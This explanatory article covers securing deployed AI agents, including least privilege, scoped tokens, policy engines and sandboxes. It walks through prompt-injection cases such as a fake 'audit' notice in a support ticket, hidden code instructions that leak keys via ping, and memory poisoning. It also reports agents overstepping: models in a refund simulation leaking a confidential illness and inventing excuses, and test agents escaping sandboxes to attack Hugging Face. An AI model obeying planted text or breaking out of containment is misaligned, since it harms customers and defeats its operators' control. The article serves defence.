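# Security-First Design and Recovery for Deployed AI Agents

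## What a deployed agent is and how it can go wrong

An AI agent is a language model that ordinary software runs in a loop, so that the model can call tools, read the results and choose its next step. Unlike a chatbot, which produces text for a person to act on, an agent edits files, moves money, changes records and sends messages itself, often without anyone approving each step. The term has no settled definition. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, defines an agent more loosely as a system that uses external tools to perform goal-directed tasks on a user's behalf.

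In security-first design, developers assume that the model will eventually do the wrong thing and build the rest of the system to keep the harm small. Recovery means noticing harm that happens anyway, stopping the agent, repairing what it did, and deciding whether to run it again. Both depend on how an agent is put together.

### The agent loop

An online shop, for example, might use an agent to handle customer support, with tools to read tickets, look up orders, issue refunds and send email. The shop operates the agent and writes its standing instructions. The customers who write the tickets are outsiders, and anyone with an email address can write one.

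A run begins when the harness, the ordinary software around the model, assembles a prompt containing the shop's standing instructions, a description of each tool and the instruction to handle the next ticket. The harness sends this prompt to the model and gets back either a final message or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "read ticket 812". The harness, not the model, carries out the call, then appends the result to the prompt and sends the whole text back to the model. Suppose the ticket reports that a €60 lamp arrived broken. The model requests the order record, then a refund of €60, then an email to the customer, reading each result before it makes the next request. The turn ends when the model produces a closing message instead of another tool call. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes these steps for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the support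 agent works in much the same way.

An agent's prompt grows as it works. Bolin points out that an agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one turn, and each request to the model includes the earlier messages and tool results. A sentence from the first ticket can therefore still be in the prompt forty steps later. When the prompt nears the limit of the context window, the most text the model can process at once, Codex replaces the conversation with a shorter stand-in. An early mistake or a planted instruction may well survive this.

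Much of the agent therefore lies outside the model. The harness may keep a memory of notes and records from past runs, which it feeds into later prompts. Attackers can also plant text there, which security researchers call memory poisoning. The harness may also load skills, which are reusable instructions for recurring jobs, such as the shop's procedure for damaged goods. According to the newsletter writer rickhigh, DeepSeek's open-source harness has a separate plug-in layer for skills, alongside tools, sessions and storage. The tools need credentials, the keys and tokens they use to log in to the order database, the payment service and the mail server. The payment service checks that the key is valid and the request is well formed, but it has no information about why the agent made the request.

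### Instructions and data in one stream of text

The harness labels each part of the prompt with a role. Bolin lists four, from highest to lowest priority: system, developer, user and assistant. Agents generally add a fifth for tool output, which the model should use as information but never obey. If models always respected these labels, the worst that any text in a ticket could cause would be a confused reply.

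In prompt injection, a language model follows instructions from untrusted content as if its user had given them. It resembles an older problem, SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection completely by passing the form's contents through a separate slot, which the database engine never interprets as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models have no equivalent slot. A model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far, and developers try to impose the distinction between instructions and data on top of that process. He concludes that prompt injection may never be fixed as completely as SQL injection. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack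 Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) likewise describes the labels and delimiters used to separate instructions from data as useful engineering practice, but not a hard security boundary.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested whether training teaches models to respect role labels even though the architecture doesn't force them to. The researchers wrapped identical passages of web text in different role labels and trained simple classifiers, called probes, to recognise the label from the model's internal activity. Only the label varied, so the probes could learn nothing else. The researchers then relabelled text written by real users as tool output. Across the four models tested, the probes still gave this text a 76–88% probability of being user text, and never more than a 20% probability of being tool output. The models were in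 effect identifying the speaker by how the text sounded rather than by its label.

The same measure predicted whether attacks succeeded. Across 1,000 attempts to make a web-reading agent upload a secret file, the attack succeeded 2% of the time when the injected command scored as least user-like on the probes and 70% when it scored as most user-like. This correlation could have another cause, but Ye and colleagues also intervened directly in a related set of attacks, whose text imitated a model's own reasoning. When they reworded the text but kept its argument, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

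Models do not follow every planted command. In one of the paper's agent tests, plain injections worked 0–2% of the time against all but one model. Ye and colleagues attribute this to models memorising familiar attacks, and they cite earlier work in which human testers who could adapt their attacks came close to 100% success against models with near-perfect benchmark scores. Their own probes covered only models of roughly 20 to 120 billion parameters, so whether the largest current systems represent roles in the same way is an open question. The evidence supports little more than the claim that models cannot reliably tell roles apart, but that is already a risk for a system that issues refunds.

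The support agent's operator also cannot simply tell it to ignore requests in tickets, because answering them is its job. In *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) call such tasks context-dependent, meaning that the agent is allowed to let what it reads determine what it does. They found that existing benchmarks mostly leave these tasks out, which makes defences that discard the context look more effective than they are.

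### An attack and an error

Suppose a support ticket begins with an ordinary complaint about a late parcel. Below it is a paragraph written to look like a notice from the shop's operations staff, asking for a list of last week's orders, with names and addresses, to be sent to an outside email address "for an audit". The harness appends the ticket to the prompt as a tool result. The model treats the paragraph as a genuine instruction, looks up the orders and requests an email containing the list. Every call is well formed and uses valid credentials. The attack breaches confidentiality by sending other customers' details outside the shop, and the shop cannot undo the disclosure.

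Researchers at Zenity, a security company, carried out a very similar attack in 2025. According to CX Today's *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records*, they built a replica of a McKinsey customer-service agent, connected it to a Salesforce test environment and extracted full customer records. The researchers' own account, *Pwn the Enterprise*, classes the attack as needing no click from a victim and notes that this particular injection no longer works. Even a small input field can carry planted text. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe putting theirs in the description field of a €0.02 bank transfer. When the recipient asked the bank's assistant for recent transactions, the assistant could deliver a convincing phishing message. This is their company's own account, and the company sells protection for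 agents, but the mechanism is a familiar one.

Now suppose there is no attacker. The customer with the broken lamp is owed €60, and the model requests the refund. The payment service pays it, but the reply gets lost and the harness records a timeout. The model finds no confirmation in its prompt, so it requests the refund again. This time the confirmation arrives, and the agent emails the customer that €60 is on its way. The shop has lost €60, and its records are wrong because the agent recorded one refund while the bank shows two. A badly written program could make the same mistake, but it would do so every time and a tester would probably find it, whereas the model may retry on one occasion and check first on the next. Such errors can also lead to more errors. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a flawed intermediate result goes back into the context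 and shapes later decisions.

Unprompted errors have cost companies money for some time. Air Canada's chatbot had no refund tool, but it misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares. A tribunal held the airline responsible and awarded him a partial refund of C$650.88 plus additional damages, according to Tom's Guide's *Air Canada tried to claim it wasn't responsible*. In a later trial, Anthropic and Andon Labs put an older Claude model in charge of a small shop. It sold goods at a loss and turned down $100 for drinks that cost $15, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test*.

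### Compromised agents, misbehaving agents and confused deputies

The agent that mailed out the address list was compromised, meaning an attacker was controlling it. Attackers can gain control through an agent's input, as here, or through its memory, tools, credentials or underlying model. The agent that paid twice was misbehaving, meaning it exceeded its task or permissions with no attacker directing it.

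Agent misbehaviour can be skilful, and it can be large in scale. In October 2026, TechRadar's *AI agents go rogue chasing a £350 train refund* reported a simulation in which Vals AI asked six current models to recover a train fare after the claim deadline had passed and told them to "try everything possible". Fable 5.1 took the illness of the passenger's mother from a confidential email and disclosed it to five organisations. Gemini 3.8 Flash invented reasons why the passenger could not complete the bank's identity checks. Opus 5.5, by contrast, sent only eight messages in twelve simulated weeks. Each model ran once, in one scenario, under an instruction that practically invited excess, so the test shows that current models can overstep in this way but is weak evidence of how often they do. On a much larger scale, PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (2026) reports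 that California is suing OpenAI over about 700 of its own test agents, which allegedly attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

The distinction matters because the two cases call for different investigations. If an agent was compromised, the attacker may still have a way in and may try again with better wording. A misbehaving agent has no attacker to shut out, but the same task may well produce the same error again. At first, responders may have only an unexplained refund to look at, which could come from either. Some cases are also hard to classify, such as when employees talked the shopkeeping agent into discounts, since a customer who haggles is not obviously an attacker.

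Much of what goes wrong when an agent serves several parties is known in computer security as the confused deputy problem. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code, kept usage statistics in a file in a system directory. So that it could write the statistics, staff gave it permission to write to any file in that directory, which also held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the billing file, and because the compiler had permission to write to it, the operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

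Hardy insists that the code producing the debugging output was correct when it was written and became wrong later, when somebody gave the compiler a new permission. The compiler drew authority from both the user who ran it and the company that had installed it, and could not specify which authority it was using for which purpose. A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its authority for them when they lack that authority themselves.

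The support agent fits the description fairly well. Its credentials let it read every order because it has to serve every customer, but the person writing a ticket has a right to see only their own orders. Real deployments have had the same flaw. In *Confused Deputies in Slack*, Beede tested two production agents in the chat service Slack for a month and found that they acted with the broad rights of service accounts, the logins that belong to software, instead of the rights of whoever had asked.

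The trick doesn't require hidden text either. In 2026 attackers took over prominent Instagram accounts by asking Meta's support assistant to attach a new email address to them. The assistant sent the verification code to the new address and then offered a password reset, without ever requiring the attackers to prove they owned the account. The assistant was a confused deputy with unusually valuable authority. The Indian Express' *How hackers used Meta's own AI to break into Instagram accounts* (2026) calls this prompt injection, but it falls outside the narrower meaning used here because the attackers were the assistant's users and asked openly.

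David C himself draws the parallel with Hardy's confused deputy problem. He says that engineers can fix a classical confused deputy, but a language model is "inherently confusable", so some risk remains whatever its developers do.

### Why prevention and recovery are both necessary

If some risk always remains, prevention alone is not enough. In experiments, Wang and colleagues tested eight defences against prompt injection and found none that combined high trustworthiness, high usefulness and low delay. Defences against attackers may also do nothing about ordinary faults, such as a lost payment confirmation.

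It would be equally mistaken to rely on repair. The shop can ask for its second €60 back and may get it, but it cannot unsend the email with the addresses. The only good time to act on that kind of harm is before it happens. Recovery also depends on preparation before the incident, such as keeping a record of what the agent does. David C adds that a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a possibility that enthusiasts tend to overlook.

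The handling of an incident has five stages:

- Prepare: before anything happens, decide who may stop the agent and keep the records and copies that a repair will need.
- Detect: notice that the agent has done something it should not have done, and establish that the alarm is real.
- Contain: keep the harm from spreading, even while its cause is unknown.
- Recover: repair the damage, clean the agent's stored state and decide whether to restart it.
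- Report: tell the people affected, and any authority with a right to know, what happened.

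## The design principles and what they require of an agent system

Preparing for an incident begins with the design of the agent system. In a security-first design, the system as a whole should stay within set bounds whatever the model does. For the support agent, one bound might be that refunds on an order never exceed its price, and another that no customer receives another customer's address. To show that the shop meets these bounds, a developer has to consider every request the model could make, including those no sensible model would make.

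Engineers had already met the same difficulty with ordinary programs. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out that security is a negative requirement, meaning that a secure system has to prevent every unauthorised use, and nobody can be sure of having thought of them all. Testers who tried to break into the general-purpose systems of the time had always found a way in. Since no one knew how to build a system without flaws, Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight principles that tend to make flaws rarer and less serious.

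### Eight principles from 1975

The best-known principle is least privilege, under which every program and user has only the privileges the job requires. To handle ticket 812, the support agent needs to read one order and refund at most €60, so it should be unable to list last week's orders or refund a second €60. Saltzer and Schroeder valued the principle mainly because it limits the damage from accidents and errors, so it is useful even when there is no attacker.

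Under fail-safe defaults, a system refuses access unless a rule permits it. The shop would let the agent send email only to the address on the order, instead of keeping a list of suspicious addresses to block. The shop will make mistakes with either approach. When it fails to permit a legitimate address, a customer complains and someone corrects the rule, but an email to a malicious address that the shop forgot to block gives no visible sign of a problem.

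Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of designs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre and five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, gives an invented example very close to the shop. An organisation's agent sorts support tickets and looks up accounts, using broad access granted at start-up. An attacker then takes over a third-party scheduling component. The agent keeps relying on its stored permissions, which lets the attacker reach account-management functions and move on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. The shop would avoid this by checking every refund against the order's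 current record, which would also catch the double refund.

Separation of privilege requires two independent parties to authorize an action, much as a bank's safe-deposit box needs two keys. For example, a refund above €200 could need both the agent's request and the approval of an employee with a different login. If a second copy of the same model gives the approval after reading the same ticket, one paragraph planted in that ticket may well trigger both the request and the approval.

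Economy of mechanism means keeping the protective parts small and simple. Ordinary users don't attempt forbidden things, so their use rarely reveals a gap in these parts, and someone has to find it by reading the code. The refund check should therefore be a short program that an employee can read in full. Open design means that the check should be safe even if attackers know how it works. The shop has to assume that attackers know the agent's standing instructions, so a secret phrase in the prompt that unlocks larger refunds would be a poor control.

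The principle of least common mechanism is to minimise whatever all users share and depend on, because each shared part is a possible path for information between them. The support agent's memory is one such part, since a note it saves while reading one customer's ticket may turn up in the prompt for the next customer's ticket. Keeping separate notes for each customer would close that path, but the agent could then learn less from one ticket to the next.

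The last principle, psychological acceptability, requires protection to be easy enough that people apply it correctly by habit. An employee who approves refunds should see "€60, broken lamp, second refund on this order" instead of a raw tool call.

Saltzer and Schroeder presented their eight principles as warnings rather than absolute rules. With less confidence, they also discussed compromise recording, in which a reliable record of a breach replaces more elaborate prevention. They worried that a clever attacker could erase the record. ASD's ACSC and its partners address the same worry by advising operators to deny agents write access to logs and to hold any request to delete a log until a person has reviewed it.

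### What agents add

These principles suit programs with a fixed purpose. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, compare an agent with an Android phone app. The app's developer can list the permissions it needs, and others can check the list against its code. An agent has no fixed program, and the permissions it needs depend on what the user has just typed. Suppose a programmer tells a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a service for managing software projects. The least-privilege policy would cover only that page and its comment box. If the programmer then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent no longer needs permission to comment. The system has to work out a new policy, and by then the prompt may contain untrusted text from the page.

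Security researchers increasingly treat the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats any program that a user runs. The model may behave well nearly all the time, but no limit should depend on that, so the rules have to be enforced outside the prompt. A standing instruction such as "never refund more than the price" is one more piece of text for the model to weigh against the ticket. If the shop puts the same rule in a policy engine, which is code outside the model that allows, denies or holds each tool call, the rule applies whatever the model has read. The Frontier Model Forum also favours limits outside the agent's reasoning loop, where manipulated text cannot override them. Prompt rules are still worth having because they reduce how often the policy engine has to deny a call.

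An operator can limit an agent's autonomy as well as its access. In December 2025 OWASP, which publishes widely used lists of software security risks, released its first list for agents. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, mention that the project had already written about "excessive agency". The new list introduces "least agency", which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* explains as giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. NHIMG's glossary entry *Least Agency* extends this to how long an agent may work and when it must hand over to a person, but says that no single standard governs the term.

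Two support agents with identical credentials can differ greatly in agency. One might handle a single ticket that an employee assigns, and stop when a payment confirmation is missing. The other might pick its own tickets overnight and retry every payment until it sees a confirmation. If the payment service keeps losing its replies, the second agent could pay dozens of customers twice before anyone arrives in the morning. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend that operators gradually widen an agent's access and autonomy as evaluations justify it, and configure the agent to stop and ask a person when a situation is uncertain.

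The agencies also tell organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. An organisation can start by working out the agent's blast radius, meaning everything it could read, change or send if an attacker fully controlled it now. Suppose the shop has 2,000 refundable orders worth €45 on average. An agent with unrestricted refund rights could then refund €90,000. If the policy engine caps refunds at €500 a day and staff check the accounts every evening, an attacker can take about €500 before someone has a chance to notice. Nobody has a good estimate of how likely the attack is, but this calculation does not need one. Where there is a choice, the agent should also use actions that the shop can reverse, such as archiving a ticket instead of deleting it.

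### The systems-problem argument

Fernandes, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, develop the 2025 paper's case for putting the bounds outside the model. Taken from both papers, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An agent's model reads text that attackers can influence, and it chooses which actions to request.
2. Nobody can guarantee that a model will never request a prohibited action.
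3. A component that usually refuses cannot secure a bound against an attacker who can keep trying.
4. The model can reach protected data and services only through interfaces that ordinary software controls.
5. Software at those interfaces can compare every request with an explicit policy and block the prohibited ones, whatever led the model to make them.
6. Developers should therefore treat the model as untrusted and enforce security at those interfaces.

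Models in agent systems routinely read text from attackers. Christodorescu and colleagues note that the same prompt can produce different outputs, and that nobody can prove a model will always enforce a policy. Attackers can also search for harmless-looking inputs that cause a violation. The researchers imagine a model that correctly denies unauthorised access 99% of the time. If attempts were independent, an attacker who sent 100 tickets would have about a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and with 500 tickets the chance would exceed 99%. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who rewords the ticket after each refusal may do better than these figures suggest.

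The argument depends mostly on the claims about interfaces, which are harder to satisfy than they look. Any component that does the checking belongs to the trusted computing base, the set of components that must work correctly for the system to be secure. In an agent system, this includes the operating system, the sandbox that isolates the agent, the policy itself and the code that applies it. All of these can have flaws, and Fernandes and colleagues concede that a policy can be wrong even when it is enforced correctly. A rule such as "No refund above the order's price" is easy to translate into code, but "Do not share sensitive data" is hard to translate because what counts as sensitive depends on the context.

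In one reported case, the policy was at fault. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked for a person's approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown domains, but it exempted ping, a command that tests whether another computer is reachable. Instructions hidden in a code file could make the agent read secret keys and, without asking for approval, run ping on an address containing them. Looking up that address sent the keys to the attacker.

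This is one of eleven real attacks that the researchers analyse, and they find an insecure flow of information in all of them. In another, planted text entered the long-term memory of ChatGPT's Mac app. The app then sent the user's later conversations to an attacker's server by requesting an invisible image whose web address contained the text of those conversations. A limit on which servers the app could contact would have blocked this even if the model failed to detect the attack. However, the researchers chose the attacks and judged the defences after the fact, which provides weaker evidence than rebuilding the agents and attacking them again. The cases make it plausible that limits outside the model would stop many attacks, but they cannot show what share.

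### Better models and outer limits

Fernandes and colleagues argue that agents still need outer limits even as developers make models harder to fool. They accept that model-level defences can substantially reduce successful attacks, and that outer controls take engineering effort and make agents slower and less useful. Their first reason is that instructions in ordinary language stay ambiguous however good the model is. If the shop tells its agent to "make it right for the customer", even a perfectly obedient model has to guess how much money that covers. Their second is that a model's behaviour can change between runs or with small changes to its input. Adding a second model as a guard does not remove the need for outer limits, because attackers can craft text against each model separately and combine the results.

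These counterarguments are convincing when a single failure would do serious damage. They are less convincing for an agent that only drafts replies for an employee to send, where a well-trained model with a very low error rate might be all the protection worth having.

More capable models also raise the opposite worry, that they will find a way through any limit placed around them. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's test agents makes this worry hard to dismiss. According to Fernandes and colleagues, OpenAI was running the agents in separate sandboxes, with some of the models' own safeguards disabled. The sandboxes restricted direct network connections but shared a service for fetching software packages. The agents used that service to pass messages between supposedly isolated runs and to make requests to the internet. They then compromised Hugging Face's infrastructure and gained administrator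 access to an OpenAI research cluster, with no outside attacker directing them.

Fernandes and colleagues blame the escape on incomplete use of the principles. The package service made outbound requests that nobody had authorised, and its shared storage connected runs that should have been isolated. Saltzer and Schroeder's warning about shared mechanisms fits the second fault almost exactly. The explanation is plausible, but if we attribute every escape to poor application of the principles, no escape can count against them. A fairer test is whether engineers can apply them fully in practice. OpenAI did not manage this with a general-purpose service at the boundary, which is a good reason to keep the trusted parts small. The incident does not support relying on the models instead, because they found the gap, although some of their safeguards were off.

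### The cost in flexibility

People use agents partly because they don't have to spell everything out. An agent asked to summarise issue 745 may find that it depends on another issue, and sensibly summarise both. An agent that reads a new tool's documentation also takes instructions from outside. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that prompt injection exploits this same ability to act on what the agent reads, so an outright ban on following outside instructions would block these useful behaviours along with the attacks.

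Both papers propose a solution modelled on web browsers. Browsers constantly run scripts from sites the user knows nothing about, but they give those scripts little authority. Similarly, a newly found instruction could change what an agent tries to do without giving it more permissions. The researchers admit that the comparison is incomplete. A browser usually knows which address a script came from and can isolate it, whereas it is often hard to tell where an instruction in a prompt came from, and nothing reliably confines the instruction once it is there. Information-flow systems, which track where data came from, address part of this problem, but they too need authorised exceptions to let agents finish ordinary tasks.

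The limits reduce flexibility more for some agents than for others. The support agent has four tools and a few routine jobs, so strict rules would rarely interfere with its work. A general assistant would lose more flexibility. The Frontier Model Forum notes that granting permissions for one task and revoking them immediately afterwards fits poorly with recurring jobs, such as updating a calendar from an inbox every day.

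The Forum's brief also describes a more selective approach, based on what some practitioners call the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An agent that lacks any one of these is much harder to use for stealing data. The support agent needs all three to do its job, so the shop can only narrow them. Restricting email to the address on the order would have stopped the planted "audit" request, but an attacker could still place a small order first and have the list sent to that order's address. The shop therefore also has to restrict which orders the agent can read.

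### Who has to do what

The Frontier Model Forum's brief and the joint guidance that NSA (2026) announced on 30 April both divide this work among several parties. Neither is binding.

| Party | Frontier Model Forum | ASD's ACSC and partners |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Anticipate how others will deploy the model; defend against prompt injection and memory poisoning | Give each agent its own identity; build in points of human control and overlapping defences |
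| Vendor or tool supplier | Named as a party, with no specific duties | Share testing, logging and rollback with developers, and secure deployment with operators |
| Deployer or operator | Sandbox the agent, limit its access, monitor it and, where appropriate, keep audit logs | Deploy in phases, assign legal accountability, require approval for high-impact actions, test incident response |
| User | Choose the uses; grant and revoke permissions | No section of their own |

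The Forum and the agencies use "developer" differently. The Forum assigns developers' duties mainly to the company behind the model, while the agencies address whoever builds the agent. A shop that connects its own payment service to another company's model is a deployer in the Forum's terms, but it may be both developer and operator in the agencies'. Under both sets of terms, the shop has to set the refund limit.

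The two documents differ more over users. The Forum holds that the potential damage from a failure scales directly with the trust and permissions a user has granted. That is reasonable for someone who runs a coding agent on their own laptop. But the shop's customers grant the support agent no permissions and cannot see what it can do, so the shop has to take on the user's duties too. The Forum represents AI developers, who benefit when responsibility moves towards deployers and users.

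The agencies ask for more on recovery than the Forum does. They recommend rollback mechanisms and tested incident procedures now, whereas the Forum says only that better records of agents' actions might one day help make those actions reversible. The agencies are also much stricter about where agents should be used, advising organisations to limit them to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to consider whether a repetitive process could be reduced or dropped instead. Taken literally, this advice rules out the support agent, which reads home addresses and pays out money. The shop could come closer to the advice by having the agent draft refunds and replies for an employee to release, but the agent would then save much less labour.

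## Limiting what an agent can reach

A shop's support agent has to look up orders even if it only drafts replies, so the shop must decide which orders it can open. Credentials limit what an agent can do in other services, such as the order database. A sandbox limits which files, programs and network addresses the agent's code can reach from the machine it runs on. An agent that runs code needs both, because a program with a narrow credential for the order database might still read an administrator's password from the disk.

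### One ticket and its credentials

The shop first gives the support agent its own identity, separate from those of employees and other agents. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend that every agent have its own cryptographic keys. They also recommend that operators keep a registry of agents, periodically compare it with the agents actually running, and refuse any key it does not list. The agent can prove its identity without a stored password, because the platform that starts it can issue it a signed identity document. *AI Identity* (2026) says an agent can exchange this document directly for access to a vault, a service that stores keys and other secrets.

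When the harness picks up ticket 812, the one about the broken lamp, it asks an authorization service for a token, a short signed record that other services can check. The token for reading the order might contain these fields:

| Field | Value | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Acting for | The customer who opened the ticket | The agent can read only what this customer may read |
| Acting party | The support agent | Logs distinguish the agent from the customer |
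| Scope | Read the lamp order | Requests for other orders fail |
| Audience | The order service | Other services reject the token |
| Lifetime | Ten minutes | A copy that turns up later is useless |

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) contrasts a token that names both the user and the agent with impersonation, in which the agent logs in as the user and the service cannot tell them apart. To issue the refund, the agent needs a second token that works only at the payment service and carries the shop's authority, since customers have no right to refund themselves. With separate tokens, the support agent reads with the customer's authority and issues refunds with the shop's, which avoids the confusion in Hardy's compiler.

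The authorization service should determine the scope from records that the ticket's author cannot edit. Anyone can type another customer's order number into a ticket, so the shop has to confirm who is writing, for instance through a login. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) surveys research systems that instead match permissions to the task by meaning, which may involve a language model. The signature on the resulting token stops anyone from widening the scope later, but it doesn't correct a scope that was too broad from the start.

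If an attacker breaks into the shop's order service and copies the tokens arriving there, the payment service will reject them because of their audience field. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post by two identity specialists at the US standards agency, lists tightly scoped, audience-restricted tokens among the measures organisations can already take. Official guidance specific to agents is less advanced. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the page for a project at NIST's cybersecurity centre, still lists the project as soliciting comments.

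An agent can use a credential without seeing it. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes an open-source sandbox in which the agent holds only a placeholder. When the agent sends a request, a proxy outside the sandbox checks the destination, replaces the placeholder with the real credential in one fixed part of the request, and forwards it. If the proxy can read the traffic, it also blocks the placeholder anywhere else and removes the credential from replies. An attacker who controls the agent therefore cannot copy the credential and use it from another computer. They can still make the agent send requests through the proxy, so the credential still needs a narrow scope.

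With these tokens, the agent reads the order, requests the €60 refund and emails the customer. The €60 limit has to apply to the total refunded with the token. If it applied to each request, a lost confirmation could still lead the agent to pay twice. After ten minutes, the services stop accepting the tokens. If the agent is still waiting for the customer to answer a question, the harness requests new tokens, and the authorization service can check whether the ticket is still open. An employee who spots an attack after two minutes should revoke the tokens at once.

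### Handing work to a sub-agent

Suppose the customer attaches a photo, and the support agent hands it to a sub-agent that judges whether the lamp is broken. If the sub-agent inherits its parent's tokens, text hidden in the photo could lead it to request refunds. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) recommends giving a sub-agent only the tools, data and contacts that its task requires. Here that means the photo and a way to return an answer.

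Existing standards only partly support limiting what an agent can reach. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) points out that OAuth, a widely used standard for granting limited access to web services, can record who delegated to whom, but that this record does not reduce the authority being delegated. *AIP* (2026) similarly criticizes A2A, a protocol through which agents work with each other, because when one agent delegates to another, A2A does not verify the first agent's authority or limit the second's. According to Zhou and Zhang, both A2A and MCP, the protocol that connects agents to tools, provide standard ways to authenticate and to grant coarse permissions. Finer limits require additional software.

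Muruaga proposes that software outside the model calculate each agent's scope. A scope S = (R, A, D, X) consists of the permitted resources R, the permitted types of action A, the permitted classes of data D and the prohibited combinations of actions X. Two scopes combine as follows:

S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

A sub-agent's permissions are those included in both its parent's scope and the scope the operator defined for its role. It must also follow every prohibition in either scope. The photo checker cannot make refunds, although its parent can, because its role does not include them. If a carelessly written role allowed refunds on every order, the parent's scope would still limit the sub-agent to refunding the lamp.

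Muruaga proves that, under these rules, the blast radius never grows from one agent to the next. The proof also requires each sub-agent to inherit the record of what its parent has already used. Otherwise the support agent could refund €60 and then create a sub-agent with a fresh €60 allowance. The result holds only if the enforcement software works correctly, and it does not show that the first scope in the chain was sensible.

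Muruaga inserted the attack's tool call directly into each run, after the first legitimate call, to test the enforcement separately from any model's resistance to injection. In AgentDojo, a collection of simulated agent tasks with planted attacks, data theft fell from between 75% and 100% to zero. His rules prohibited an agent from reading something confidential and then sending it out, which theft requires. Attacks that he classes as manipulation were harder to stop, but fell from 90.5% to 12.1% when he also checked each action against the declared task. The rules added well under a millisecond per decision, but in two settings they lowered the agents' usefulness scores by 8.6 and 13.9 percentage points. These results come from one researcher testing his own design, though strict limits could plausibly reduce usefulness this much.

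A sub-agent's authority should also expire. Zhou and Zhang observe that a delegated agent can keep working after its parent has changed plans, so the photo checker's access should expire no later than the support agent's. ASD's ACSC and its partners would let agents delegate without approval only if each grant has an explicit expiry time and a recorded chain of delegation. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) cites a formal argument that one unverifiable agent in such a chain undermines the verification of every agent after it.

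### The blast radius of two credentials

Suppose the shop has 50,000 customers and its order service answers ten requests a second. The support agent handles 300 tickets a day, each from a different customer. The shop could give the agent one credential that lasts 90 days and lets it read every customer's records, or a new credential for each ticket that lasts ten minutes and lets it read only that customer's records.

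An attacker who steals the broad credential on its first day can copy all 50,000 records in about 83 minutes, at 10 records per second. Cutting the credential's lifetime from 90 days to one day would not protect any of them, so the shop has to narrow the scope as well. A short lifetime helps more when an attacker finds an old credential, perhaps in a log file from the week before.

| What the attacker obtains | Records exposed: all customers, 90 days | Records exposed: one customer, ten minutes |
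|---|---:|---:|
| A newly issued credential | 50,000 | 1 |
| A credential in a week-old log | 50,000 | 0 |
| Control of the agent for ten days | 50,000 | Up to 3,000 |

An attacker who controls the agent itself receives a new credential with every ticket, so the narrow credential doesn't limit the loss to one record. But the attacker would now need at least 167 days to reach all 50,000 customers, which gives the shop far more time to notice. They would also have to keep control from one ticket to the next, which is difficult if every ticket starts on a clean machine without shared notes.

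Narrow credentials also defeat the planted "audit" request. The token now acts for whoever opened the ticket, here the attacker, so the order service would block access to every order except the attacker's own, even if the model tried to carry out the request. A full estimate would also count what the agent can change or send, which the shop can work out the same way.

### What each sandbox shares with its host

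Suppose the shop now lets the agent write and run short scripts, for example to total a trade customer's spreadsheet of damaged goods. A planted instruction could make the agent run a hostile program that bypasses its four tools. The shop can run these scripts in a confined process, a container or a virtual machine. These differ mainly in how much they share with the host computer, especially whether they share its kernel, the core of the operating system that controls files, memory and devices.

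| Sandbox | Shares with the host | What a failure exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Confined process | The kernel, plus whatever files and network access its rules leave open | Other files and programs under the same user account, or the whole host if the flaw is in the kernel |
| Container | The kernel, though it has its own view of files, processes and the network | The host and the other containers on it |
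| Virtual machine | The hardware and the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines; it has its own kernel | The host and the other virtual machines on it |

Virtual machines are safer than containers mainly because they give hostile code less to attack, though a complete failure of either is about as serious. A program in a container can make most of the requests of the host's kernel that an ordinary program can, and Ghosh notes that a kernel bug in one container is a bug in all of them. A program in a virtual machine first has to get past a separate kernel, and can then attack only the hypervisor and a few simulated devices.

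The tool gVisor is an intermediate option that intercepts a container's requests and handles them in its own substitute kernel. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a healthcare deployment in which gVisor added about 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection and slowed sequential file reads by roughly 20 to 40%. The model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond, so users would hardly notice the difference.

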